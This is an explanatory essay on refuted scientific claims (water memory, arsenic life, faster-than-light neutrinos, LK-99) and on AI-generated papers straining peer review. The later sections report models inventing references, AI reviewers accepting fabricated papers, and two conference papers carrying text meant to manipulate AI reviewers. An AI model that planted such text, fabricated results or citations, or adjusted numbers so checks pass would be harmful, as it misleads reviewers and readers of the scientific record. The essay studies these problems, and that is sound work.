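Jacques Benveniste, who ran a government laboratory near Paris, worked with basophils, white blood cells whose granules release histamine in an allergic reaction. A certain antibody makes basophils empty their granules. A dye stains only full cells red, so his group measured the reaction by counting the remaining red cells under a microscope. They diluted the antibody tenfold up to 120 times in a row, shaking the tube hard each time, and the cells still seemed to react.

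Rousseau quotes Benveniste's estimate that the last tube held 10⁻¹⁰⁷ molecules of the antibody. Each of the 120 steps divided the number by ten, so the first tube must have held about 10¹³ molecules. About one was left after the thirteenth step, and the remaining 107 steps only diluted water with water. About 80 per cent of the cells reacted at the first two dilutions. After that the figure fluctuated around 20 per cent, however far the dilution went. Benveniste suggested that the water had acted as a template for the antibody.

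*Nature* held Benveniste's paper for two years and insisted that independent laboratories repeat the work. Researchers in Israel, Italy and Canada also got the effect and became co-authors, and the journal published the paper on 30 June 1988 with a warning to readers. The replications were less independent than they looked, because the other laboratories also relied on people counting stained cells by eye. A laboratory that learned the method could also pick up a bias in the counting, as Latimer probably picked up a bias when he learned Allison's technique.

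The journal had also arranged to send three investigators: its editor, John Maddox, who had trained as a physicist; Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific fraud; and James Randi, a professional magician. Rousseau says they stayed three weeks, but The Scientist's *Criticism Builds Over Nature Investigation*, written that September, describes a week of experiments. They watched seven repetitions. According to Science Frontiers, four were positive, and the three negative ones were the only double-blind tests.

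For those three, the team coded the tubes so that nobody counting cells knew which ones had held the antibody. Randi wrapped the key to the code in foil, sealed it in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. The laboratory's staff watched him too, because of his "reputation for sleight of hand" (Time, *The Water That Lost Its Memory*). Before opening the envelope, the investigators asked whether anyone objected to the procedure, and nobody did. That agreement, which Wood never got for his secret tests in Nancy, made later excuses much harder to believe. The counts showed no effect at high dilution.

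The investigators found a second problem in the notebooks. Two counts of the same sample should differ by chance, because each covers different cells. If the average count is n, single counts scatter by about √n, and the difference between two of them by about √(2n). For an average of 80 red cells, that is about 13. Benveniste's duplicate counts agreed more closely than this kind of calculation predicts, except in the double-blind experiments. The most likely reason is that whoever made the second count knew the first and unintentionally biased the second towards it. Rousseau adds that when a control sample reacted more than the diluted antibody did, the group assumed a mistake and counted again. It did not recount favourable results in the same way, so mistakes in its favour went uncorrected.

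Such a check needs only the raw numbers, so anyone with the notebooks could have done it before the paper came out. It shows that the counts were not the independent measurements they appeared to be, but it can't show that the effect is absent.

Maddox, Randi and Stewart published their report on 28 July, four weeks after the original paper. They wrote that the laboratory had "fostered and then cherished a delusion" about its data, but they did not allege fraud. Benveniste called the visit a masquerade and compared it to the Salem witch hunts. He also wrote, "It may be that all of us are wrong in good faith", and called this ordinary science, not a crime. Rousseau answers that self-delusion is not ordinary science. Benveniste did have a fair complaint about the editor's fellow investigators, because a fraud investigator and a magician are an odd choice for judging an honest mistake. *Nature*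 had also published, investigated and judged the same paper.

Benveniste never withdrew the claim. In an account at The Anomalist, he maintained that ten researchers had later confirmed the effect, often in blind experiments. Dutch and British groups reported in 1992 and 1993 that they could not reproduce it, and Benveniste objected that the British had not followed his methods. By 1997 he believed he could record the water's signal and send it down a telephone line. A team funded by the US Defense Department tested a version of this with his equipment. It got a few positive results, but only when one member of his group ran the machine, and in 2006 it reported no replicable effect. Most immunologists had stopped paying attention long before then. Elton and Spencer note that two Nobel laureates, Brian Josephson and Luc Montagnier, have endorsed water memory.

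### DNA that should have fallen apart

In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a NASA astrobiology fellow, and eleven colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Every known organism needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Arsenic is directly below it in the periodic table, and arsenate is similar enough to phosphate that cells can take it up by mistake. The strain, GFAJ-1, grew in a medium with plenty of arsenate and no added phosphate, but not when neither was added. The team measured the arsenic in slices of gel that contained the strain's DNA, and estimated that arsenic had replaced about 4 per cent of the phosphorus. NASA had said its press conference would discuss a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life, and some people expected it to announce the discovery of aliens.

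The medium with no added phosphate still contained 3 to 4 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity, by the team's own measurement. Earlier work on microbes suggested that this was enough for moderate growth. Critics also objected that the bonds arsenate would have to form in DNA break very quickly in water. If arsenate replaced 4 per cent of the phosphate, one link in every 25 would be weak. *Science* published eight critical comments in 2011. Wolfe-Simon's team replied that proteins inside the cell might protect the bonds.

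Rosemary Redfield of the University of British Columbia got the strain from the original team and, with colleagues at Princeton, tested whether its DNA contained arsenic. *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) describes how they extracted the DNA, stripped off the proteins and refrigerated it for two months. The pieces were still more than 30,000 bases long. Any weak links formed by arsenic had to be at least 25,000 bases apart, a thousand times further than the original estimate implied.

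They also rinsed the DNA three times with distilled water. Before rinsing, it carried about as much arsenate as Wolfe-Simon had reported, and the rinses removed nearly all of it. They found no arsenate bound into the DNA, using a mass spectrometer that could have detected one arsenic atom per thousand phosphorus atoms. The original team had apparently measured residue from the growth medium.

Redfield's group did not repeat the experiment exactly. GFAJ-1 would not grow in the published medium until they added a little glutamate, an amino acid. They never worked out why, but suggested that an impurity in the original arsenate might have had the same effect. This difference gave the original team grounds to object, mainly to the growth results. It does little to support their DNA measurement, because the new samples contained a similar amount of arsenic and water washed it off.

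A second group, led by Julia Vorholt, used very pure chemicals and showed that GFAJ-1 cannot grow without phosphate (summarised in Huertas and Michán, 2012, *Indispensable or toxic?*). The group found arsenic attached to some sugars, but the cells played no part in forming these compounds. Both papers appeared in *Science* in July 2012, nineteen months after the announcement, though Redfield's group had posted theirs that January.

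GFAJ-1 turned out to be good at keeping arsenic out. One of its proteins binds phosphate 4,500 times more readily than arsenate. *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1* ranks it among the most arsenic-resistant microbes described.

In *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*, Wolfe-Simon told Science News that arsenic might still enter the cell's molecules, in amounts too small to find easily and too unstable to survive opening the cell. This is much weaker than the earlier claim of 4 per cent, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would refute it.

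### Thirteen years between the refutation and the retraction

By the end of 2012 most specialists had rejected the arsenic life paper's main claim, but the paper stayed in the journal as an ordinary research article until *Science* retracted it on 24 July 2025. Experiments change what people who follow a subject believe, but an editor has to decide to change the record. That change matters most when the paper is found by someone who doesn't follow the subject, such as a student or a researcher from another field, or by a program that collects papers by keyword.

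Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains why the retraction took so long. In 2012 *Science*'s editors retracted papers on their own initiative only for data manipulation, and they have never suspected misconduct in this case. The journal now also retracts a paper if its experiments do not support its main conclusions. A New York Times reporter revived the matter by contacting the journal while preparing a profile of Wolfe-Simon. By then the paper had 326 citations, some of them from its critics.

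Most of the authors signed a letter of protest. "We stand by the data as reported," they wrote, arguing that disputes over how well evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science and no reason to retract. One of them, the geochemist Ariel Anbar, said the journal had never given the authors a clear statement of the error. The retraction notice does not mention contamination. The editors raised it only in a blog post, which the authors had not seen beforehand. Anbar said a critic had raised contamination in 2011 and the authors had answered it then.

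People outside the team also disagreed about the retraction. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports that a NASA official asked the journal to reconsider. The chemist Steven Benner, the sceptic on the panel at NASA's 2010 press conference, thought the paper should stay as "an object lesson on how wonky results get fixed". Leonid Kruglyak, one of Redfield's co-authors, supported the retraction. The research ethicist Patricia Foster did too, because readers would then see a warning whenever they opened the paper, but she wanted the notice to make clear that nobody suspected misconduct.

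Anbar's complaint about procedure is fair, because a journal that retracts a paper for error should say what the error was. His broader argument, that the two sides interpret the same data differently, is weaker. The dispute was over whether anyone had cleaned the DNA properly before measuring it, and Redfield answered that question by rinsing the DNA. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper came out, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments themselves in all that time.

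A retraction may do little to warn careless readers. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Science News that more than 90 per cent of retracted papers are still cited as if they had never been retracted. Holden Thorp, the current editor-in-chief of *Science*, said the journal had no plans to review its other disputed papers. To act on a complaint, it needs a detailed technical challenge and some way to check the data if the authors refuse to help, and the two replications supplied both for arsenic life.

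### Sixty nanoseconds

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos rarely interact with anything, so the beam passed straight through the rock. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would, a lead of about 18 metres.

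The physicists who announced the fast neutrinos had looked for a mistake and failed to find one. They published the result with a request for further checks and did not claim a discovery. The signal was clearer than that of N-rays. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, so chance fluctuation was a very poor explanation.

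Two tests of the claim didn't involve OPERA's clocks. In 1987, light and neutrinos from a supernova had reached the Earth within hours of each other after travelling for about 168,000 years. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the fraction OPERA reported, 2.4 parts in 100,000, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had far less energy than CERN's, and perhaps only energetic neutrinos travelled faster than light. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow answered most of this objection by calculating that faster-than-light neutrinos should lose energy along the way by emitting photons and electron-positron pairs. ICARUS, a second detector at Gran Sasso, looked for such pairs in the same beam and found none. Like the missing neutrons in cold fusion, the missing pairs counted against the claim without anyone having to repeat the original measurement.

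Some physicists suspected OPERA's statistics. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, about 180 times longer than the neutrinos' apparent lead, so nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The collaboration had to match the pattern of some 15,000 arrivals to that of the bursts. In the autumn of 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let OPERA time each neutrino separately. The neutrinos still came about 60 nanoseconds early. The short pulses were a sound test of the statistical method, but OPERA was still using the same clock.

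The fault was in the clock. A GPS receiver on the surface supplied the time, and an optical fibre about 8 kilometres long carried the signal underground. Because the fibre's connector was not fully plugged in, less light got through and the receiver at the far end took longer to respond. The underground clock therefore ran slightly late and recorded every arrival too early. The collaboration also found an oscillator running at the wrong rate, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. It found both faults while the beam was off for the winter and announced them in February 2012.

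Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, reported in March that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had arrived, on average, within 0.3 nanoseconds of the expected time, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. ICARUS used the same beam and the same GPS link between the two laboratories as OPERA, but a different clock connection. An error in the beam or the GPS link would have made the ICARUS neutrinos look early too, so the mistake had to be in something that only OPERA used. These seven neutrinos were therefore more useful for locating the error than OPERA's 15,000, which were timed through the faulty connection.

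The July 2012 revision of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrected for both faults and put the neutrinos' lead over light at 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with no lead. In 2012, two other detectors at Gran Sasso, Borexino and LVD, also measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light.

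The published record on OPERA's fast neutrinos changed almost as quickly as belief did, because the OPERA team corrected its own paper. Most outsiders said the result was probably wrong, but only OPERA's members could have found the loose connector.

### A superconductor from the chemistry cupboard

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance and expel magnetic fields. All the confirmed ones need either extreme cold or very high pressure. In July 2023 a South Korean group led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon posted two preprints, papers put online before peer review, about a lead mineral containing some copper, which they called LK-99. They reported that it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures above the boiling point of water. Their evidence was a sharp drop in resistance as the sample cooled, some magnetic measurements, and a video of a flake with one edge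 floating above a magnet.

The recipe required common chemicals, a furnace and a few days, and within a week people were trying it in university laboratories and a few kitchens, often posting their progress online. The first results were mixed. One early preprint reported in its title the "successful growth" and magnetic levitation of LK-99, while other early tests showed no superconductivity.

The explanation was partly visible in the recipe. It heats lanarkite, a compound of lead, sulphur and oxygen, with copper phosphide. If LK-99 forms, the atoms can balance like this:

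5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 5 Cu₂S + Pb + 7 Cu

The reaction produces LK-99 and, from the leftover sulphur, copper sulphide (Cu₂S), with five units of copper sulphide for each unit of LK-99. When copper sulphide cools through about 385 kelvin (112 °C), its crystal structure changes and its resistance falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On a graph, this drop looks a lot like a material becoming a superconductor.

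Physicists in Beijing measured the resistance of pure copper sulphide and of a mixture of it with LK-99. *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O containing Cu₂S* (2023), posted in August, reported the same sharp drop in both, but the resistance did not reach zero in either. A week later a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart announced that it had grown pure crystals of LK-99 by a method that avoids sulphur. The crystals were transparent, purple and insulating. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), which surveys the first weeks of attempts, found no group that had reproduced the claimed superconductivity.

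*The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu₂S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reports that dissolving the copper sulphide out of LK-99 samples with ammonia left a semiconductor that magnets weakly repel. Such weak repulsion does not require superconductivity. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), experimenters followed the Korean recipe closely and reproduced the odd electrical and magnetic behaviour. A sample without copper sulphide showed none of it and had a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, more than 10¹⁶ times that of copper. Copper sulphide alone behaved as the original samples had.

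The LK-99 experimenters reproduced the signal, then showed that it appeared only when the impurity was present. This was a better refutation than repeated failures to reproduce the signal would have been, because nobody could accuse them of making the wrong material. Supporters of cold fusion, by contrast, could always say that a cell producing no heat was a bad cell. Rousseau had similarly matched polywater's spectrum with that of sweat, but he had to work with micrograms, whereas anyone with a furnace could make a pellet of LK-99.

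### Attention for one claim at a time

| Claim | From announcement to decisive test | What the test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Water memory | 4 weeks | Permission to enter one laboratory, and coded tubes |
| Arsenic life | 13 months | The original strain, careful washing and a mass spectrometer |
| Fast neutrinos | 5 to 6 months | OPERA's own clock link, or another detector in the same beam |
| LK-99 | 3 to 4 weeks | Common chemicals, a furnace and resistance measurements |

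The claims about water memory and LK-99 took about equally long to refute, for different reasons. *Nature* had arranged to visit the water memory laboratory before it published the paper, and three people carried out the investigation. Nobody organized the checks on LK-99, but the prediction of zero resistance was clear, and any laboratory in the field could test it. Thousands of specialists were interested because a real room-temperature superconductor would have changed their subject and probably earned a Nobel Prize. Among so many people, some happened to know about copper sulphide and others to have the right crystal furnace.

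Nobody counted the hours spent on LK-99. As a rough guess, if a hundred groups of three people each spent two weeks on it, they did 600 person-weeks of work, or nearly twelve years for one person. Ten such claims in the same month would require more than a century of combined work from the same people, using the same furnaces.

Most of that effort was redundant. Perhaps five or six groups did the experiments that mattered. If someone could have picked those groups in advance, the others could have tested something else, but nobody knew in July 2023 that a sulphur compound explained the results. The duplication also helped settle the matter quickly, because laboratories that had never spoken to one another reached the same conclusion. A coordinator could probably have used the same people to test several claims, but hardly hundreds.

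Specialists dropped their own work to test LK-99 because it was a single claim, and they would not do so every week. They also chose it because it promised a room-temperature superconductor. They would have ignored a preprint that reported a slightly better battery material, even if the material had the same sort of impurity. Such a claim would also make a less clear-cut prediction. If the preprint reported a 5 per cent improvement and a second laboratory measured 1 per cent, the two laboratories could argue about technique for years.

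Arsenic life is probably closer to how an ordinary wrong paper gets corrected, though even it got unusual attention. Despite a NASA press conference, worldwide coverage and eight published critiques, Redfield's group needed more than a year to show that the arsenic washed off.

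## Cheap papers and the strain on peer review, 2022 to 2026

The first LK-99 preprints appeared on arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists, usually unpaid, to judge a paper before accepting it. Hundreds of people could drop their own work to study LK-99 because it was one claim. In October 2026 arXiv received 42,152 submissions, a monthly record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

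Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or about 10 per cent a year, according to arXiv's own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). They then grew by about 40 per cent a year, reaching 40,363 two years later. Boboris attributes part of this growth to AI tools, but some fields were growing quickly anyway. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, according to *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). Much of that increase must come from more people working on machine learning.

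### More papers per author

Following individual authors is a better way to isolate the effect of language models. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use, and compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Output after adoption was 36 per cent higher on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN.

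This doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, because someone with many finished results has a good reason to try a writing tool, and an author who posts more papers has more chances to be flagged. But the data stop before AI research agents were in common use, so the effect may well be larger now. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's finding that the share of economics papers on arXiv with at least one passage that looked AI-written rose from almost zero in 2022 to nearly half.

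Authors can write some kinds of paper almost from a template. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey provides free data on the health of thousands of Americans, and a formulaic paper reports an association between one measurement and one disease in that data. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues at the University of Surrey searched for such papers for a 2025 article in *PLOS Biology*. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. They suspected AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts, but a count of papers can't show who wrote them. A hundred measurements and fifty diseases make 5,000 pairs, each a possible paper, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about 250 pairs would show an association even if none were real.

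Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, said in 2024 that its research agent, the AI Scientist, could produce a complete machine-learning paper for about $15. The experiments were small computer programs, so the price included no laboratory costs. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Science at LLM Speed* that one manuscript from the next version scored above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop, although people had chosen the initial ideas and picked the best run. When the developers inspected the work, they found missing citations, misread figures, and test examples that might also have influenced development.

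### What polish used to tell a reader

Good writing has never proved that a result is right, but it used to be some evidence of care. An author who understands an experiment can explain it clearly in, say, two weeks. An author who doesn't has to work around the gaps, and might need eight weeks to write something equally coherent. If a publication is worth five weeks of work to either of them, only the careful author will bother. Economists call this a signal, and it works as long as

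cost to a careful author < value of publishing < cost to a careless author.

When software cuts both costs to an afternoon, both authors produce polished papers and the reader can no longer tell them apart.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that 90 per cent of the sound papers are well written but only 15 per cent of the unsound ones are. Then 360 sound papers and 90 unsound ones are well written. Suppose too that a reader has time for 50 papers and reads only well-written ones.

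| Situation | Share of well-written papers that are sound | Sound papers among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 |
| Every paper is polished | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 20 |
| Every paper is polished, and there are 1,000 more unsound ones | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 10 |

In the last case, a reader would need to read 200 papers to find 40 sound ones, where 50 used to be enough. The numbers are invented, and it is pessimistic to assume that every additional paper is unsound. Still, two-thirds of the damage in the example occurs before anyone writes an extra paper.

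Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of this in real papers. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They saw the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024. But complexity is a poor measure of polish, and reviewers may have marked some papers down because the prose sounded machine-written.

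Polished prose was also an unfair signal of quality, because a careful chemist in Seoul who wrote in English as a second language had to work much harder to produce it than an equally careful one in Boston. Output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43 per cent on arXiv and 89 per cent on bioRxiv, and some of the extra papers are presumably good work that used to take too long to write up. If editors respond to the loss of this signal by relying on famous names and universities, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear, these authors will lose what they gained.

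### What editors contributed in earlier episodes

Journal review did not stop N-rays, polywater or cold fusion at the start. The Academy's weekly journal published Blondlot's papers, *Science* published Lippincott's spectrum of polywater, and an electrochemistry journal published Pons and Fleischmann's report of fusion. Referees read manuscripts, but most of the errors were in the experiments themselves, in Blondlot's dark room in Nancy or inside the glass capillaries that held polywater.

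Some of the evidence against these claims was in the papers themselves, though. Before publication, a referee with the right knowledge could have pointed out that Blondlot's beam was too wide, that the neutrons expected from cold fusion were missing, or that the LK-99 recipe would also make copper sulphide.

Editors did more later on. By Langmuir's account, the American Chemical Society stopped taking papers on the Allison effect. *Nature* required replications before it printed Benveniste's paper. *Comptes rendus* printed nothing on N-rays in 1905, which could mean either that its editors refused papers or that authors stopped sending them. People shut out of the main journals also lose their critics, as happened with cold fusion, but refusing papers did at least save readers' time once the experts had made up their minds.

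That kind of refusal depends on recognising the topic. An editor in 1972 could turn away a paper because it was about polywater. Papers that each link one blood measurement to one disease don't share a single topic, since both the measurement and the disease may change from one paper to the next. Editors can still refuse all papers of this type, but they will then turn away good ones too.

### Reviewers who use AI

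The 2026 ICLR conference needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people in about two weeks, an average of just over four each. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on all the reviews and classified 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated. It found some sign of AI in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but it also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and classified none of them as fully AI-generated. It is therefore unlikely that most of the 15,899 were false positives, unless reviewers' own writing has since come to resemble AI text.

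ICLR had already ruled that reviewers could use a language model if they disclosed it. In its response to complaints about poor reviews, it repeated this rule and added that reviewers were responsible for whatever the model wrote. Journals differ in how much they allow: the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while Elsevier, which publishes a competing journal, forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool.

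AI can improve a human reviewer's report. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, which Meiklejohn describes, some reviewers received a model's suggestions about vague comments and possible misunderstandings. Some revised their reports, and evaluators who didn't know which reviewers had received help found the revised reports more informative. However, the trial tested whether the reports were clearer, and a reviewer can still approve a false result in a clearer report.

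### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers in the field. An invented reference in a paper means that nobody looked the source up, so it is a useful test of how much checking goes on. The paper's conclusion may still be true.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large databases of academic work for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN, and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They estimated about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across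 the four archives they studied. Most affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real ones.

In a *Lancet* audit published in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers from more than three years of PubMed Central, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that number for August 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* group could verify only references with a DOI or PubMed number, standard identifiers for papers. Their audit would have missed invented references without one, while the larger estimate could include some real sources that have become harder to find. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with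 an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85 per cent of the invented ones remained in the published journal version. They also estimated that 79 per cent of invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conference series, where authors and reviewers should understand language models better than most.

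Referees have never routinely looked up every reference. Software can now do most of this checking. The ICLR organisers screened the references in their 2026 submissions and rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference. Their system also flagged references to real papers, some because their titles had been translated, so at least three people examined each confirmed case.

### Rationing at arXiv

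arXiv does not review papers in full. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs there and meets basic standards, and their time has become the limit. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, describes four restrictions in about a year:

- In late 2025, arXiv stopped taking computer-science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere.
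- In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
- In October it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

The first restriction targeted review articles and so missed most AI-generated papers. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, reports that AI text was more common in review articles than in other papers, but that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one.

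The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This standard protects honest authors from unreliable detectors and makes violations quick to prove. But it catches people who are careless about the text, and someone who invents an experiment and then checks the bibliography can evade it. Integrity experts also doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for detecting AI problems exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date.

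The two-paper limit doesn't require anyone to judge quality. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and delaying everyone else's. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' spare time, and that a researcher with automated experiments may have more than two genuine results a month. The objection is reasonable, but arXiv calls the limit a stopgap, and such a researcher can still post the results elsewhere. October's record doesn't show that the limit failed, because submissions might have risen further without it. Most authors never send two papers a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

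### AI reviewers and invented experiments

If there are too few human reviewers, conferences could let AI review whole papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how such reviewers would handle fabricated papers. A model wrote machine-learning papers with results, graphs and tables, but nobody had run any experiments. Three other models from 2025 then scored the papers. To set a pass mark, the researchers first had the same three models score 200 real ICLR submissions, then chose the score that would accept about 32 per cent of them, the conference's actual acceptance rate.

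The AI reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 per cent of the fabricated papers, depending on how the writing model presented its results. With a slightly lower pass mark, they accepted between 49 and 82 per cent. The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well as real submissions. Of the three reviewers, the one that raised integrity concerns most often did so for 26 to 51 per cent of the papers, but it often gave those papers a passing score.

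The researchers next gave the models 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ones and asked them to identify the fabrications. Accuracy ranged from 45 to 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best model flagged 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also 45 per cent of the real ones. If a conference received 1,000 submissions, 50 of them fabricated, this model would flag about 41 fabricated papers and 427 real ones, so more than nine in ten of the papers it flagged would be real. When the researchers asked the models to look for fabrication while reviewing, the models gave more warnings but also accepted 44 per cent of papers, up from 28 per cent.

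The three AI reviewers could see only the paper, with no code or data to check, and better models have since replaced them. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. They might have accepted many of the same papers, since they also can't tell from a table whether anyone did the work.

A conference called Agents4Science tried combining AI and human review in 2025. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), AI systems wrote the papers, three models scored them, and the 79 papers with the best average scores went to human experts who had not seen the AI reviews. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This moderate agreement may reflect strengths in the papers, or it may reflect a shared preference for a certain style, learned from similar training data. Two papers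 contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers' software caught both.

### Cheap criticism

The more hopeful argument is that AI has reduced the work of criticizing papers as much as the work of producing them, so reviewers may be able to keep up. Good evidence supports part of this argument.

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from two copies of GPT-5, one to find mistakes and one to throw out false alarms. It looked only for errors with a definite right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from leading machine-learning venues. The researchers checked 316 of these by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. To measure how many errors it missed, they planted 90 in their own papers, and it caught 60 per cent.

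Most of the mistakes were minor. Of the 263 that the researchers confirmed, they thought 86 might matter to a reader's understanding of the results. One paper said a public dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Reported mistakes in papers from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, rose from an average of 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Sloppy use of AI may have contributed, but ICLR papers from 2018 already averaged 4.1.

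For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems and settings. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, because different systems missed different errors. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the AI reviews raised the possibility that there were others. Readers need that statement to judge whether the researchers picked out the results that worked, as Rhine did when he put low scores away in a filing cabinet.

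There is also evidence that AI criticism can be better than human criticism. *PaperCritic* (2026) compares individual points from human and AI reviews of 989 ICLR papers. Models wrote 73 per cent of the sound and substantive points, and people wrote 81 per cent of the unsound ones. The ratio of good points to bad ones was therefore about eleven times higher for the models, regardless of how many points each side made. The human reviewers were busy volunteers, but they are also the people AI would assist or replace.

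These results are easier to reconcile with *BadScientist* if reviewing involves more than one skill. A checker needs only the paper to find a table that contradicts the text. But a fabricated paper can be fully consistent because its author chose all the numbers, and real data are often messier. The checkers may therefore be good at finding honest mistakes but poor at telling whether an experiment took place.

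Litvak's best system cost 30 cents a paper, so it could have checked every arXiv submission of October 2026 for about $12,600. But it made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 51 on each, and only 71 of those matched planted errors. Some of the others were probably real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. At that rate, the system would have made more than two million comments on October's papers, and reading them at one a minute would take about 36,000 hours. Bianchi's checker made only about five comments a paper, but it missed four in ten planted errors. Software could also sort the comments, but someone would have to measure how often it discarded important ones.

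Authors can also buy the same check before they submit. If it finds that two numbers don't match, a careful author will go back to the data, but a careless one can ask a model to make them match, and both papers will then pass. If every author runs the check first, readers will learn as little from a clean report as they do now from good prose. A checker could probably have produced Schenck's objection to Blondlot's slit in less than a minute. Blondlot could have answered it by adding a sentence about a lens, and readers would not have known whether the lens was there.

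## How AI systems propose, judge and report hypotheses

Much of Blondlot's trouble came from his habits, such as never seriously considering that N-rays might not exist. AI research agents now choose hypotheses, select runs and write up results themselves, and since 2025 researchers have been measuring whether the agents' habits are any better.

### Predicting that nothing will happen

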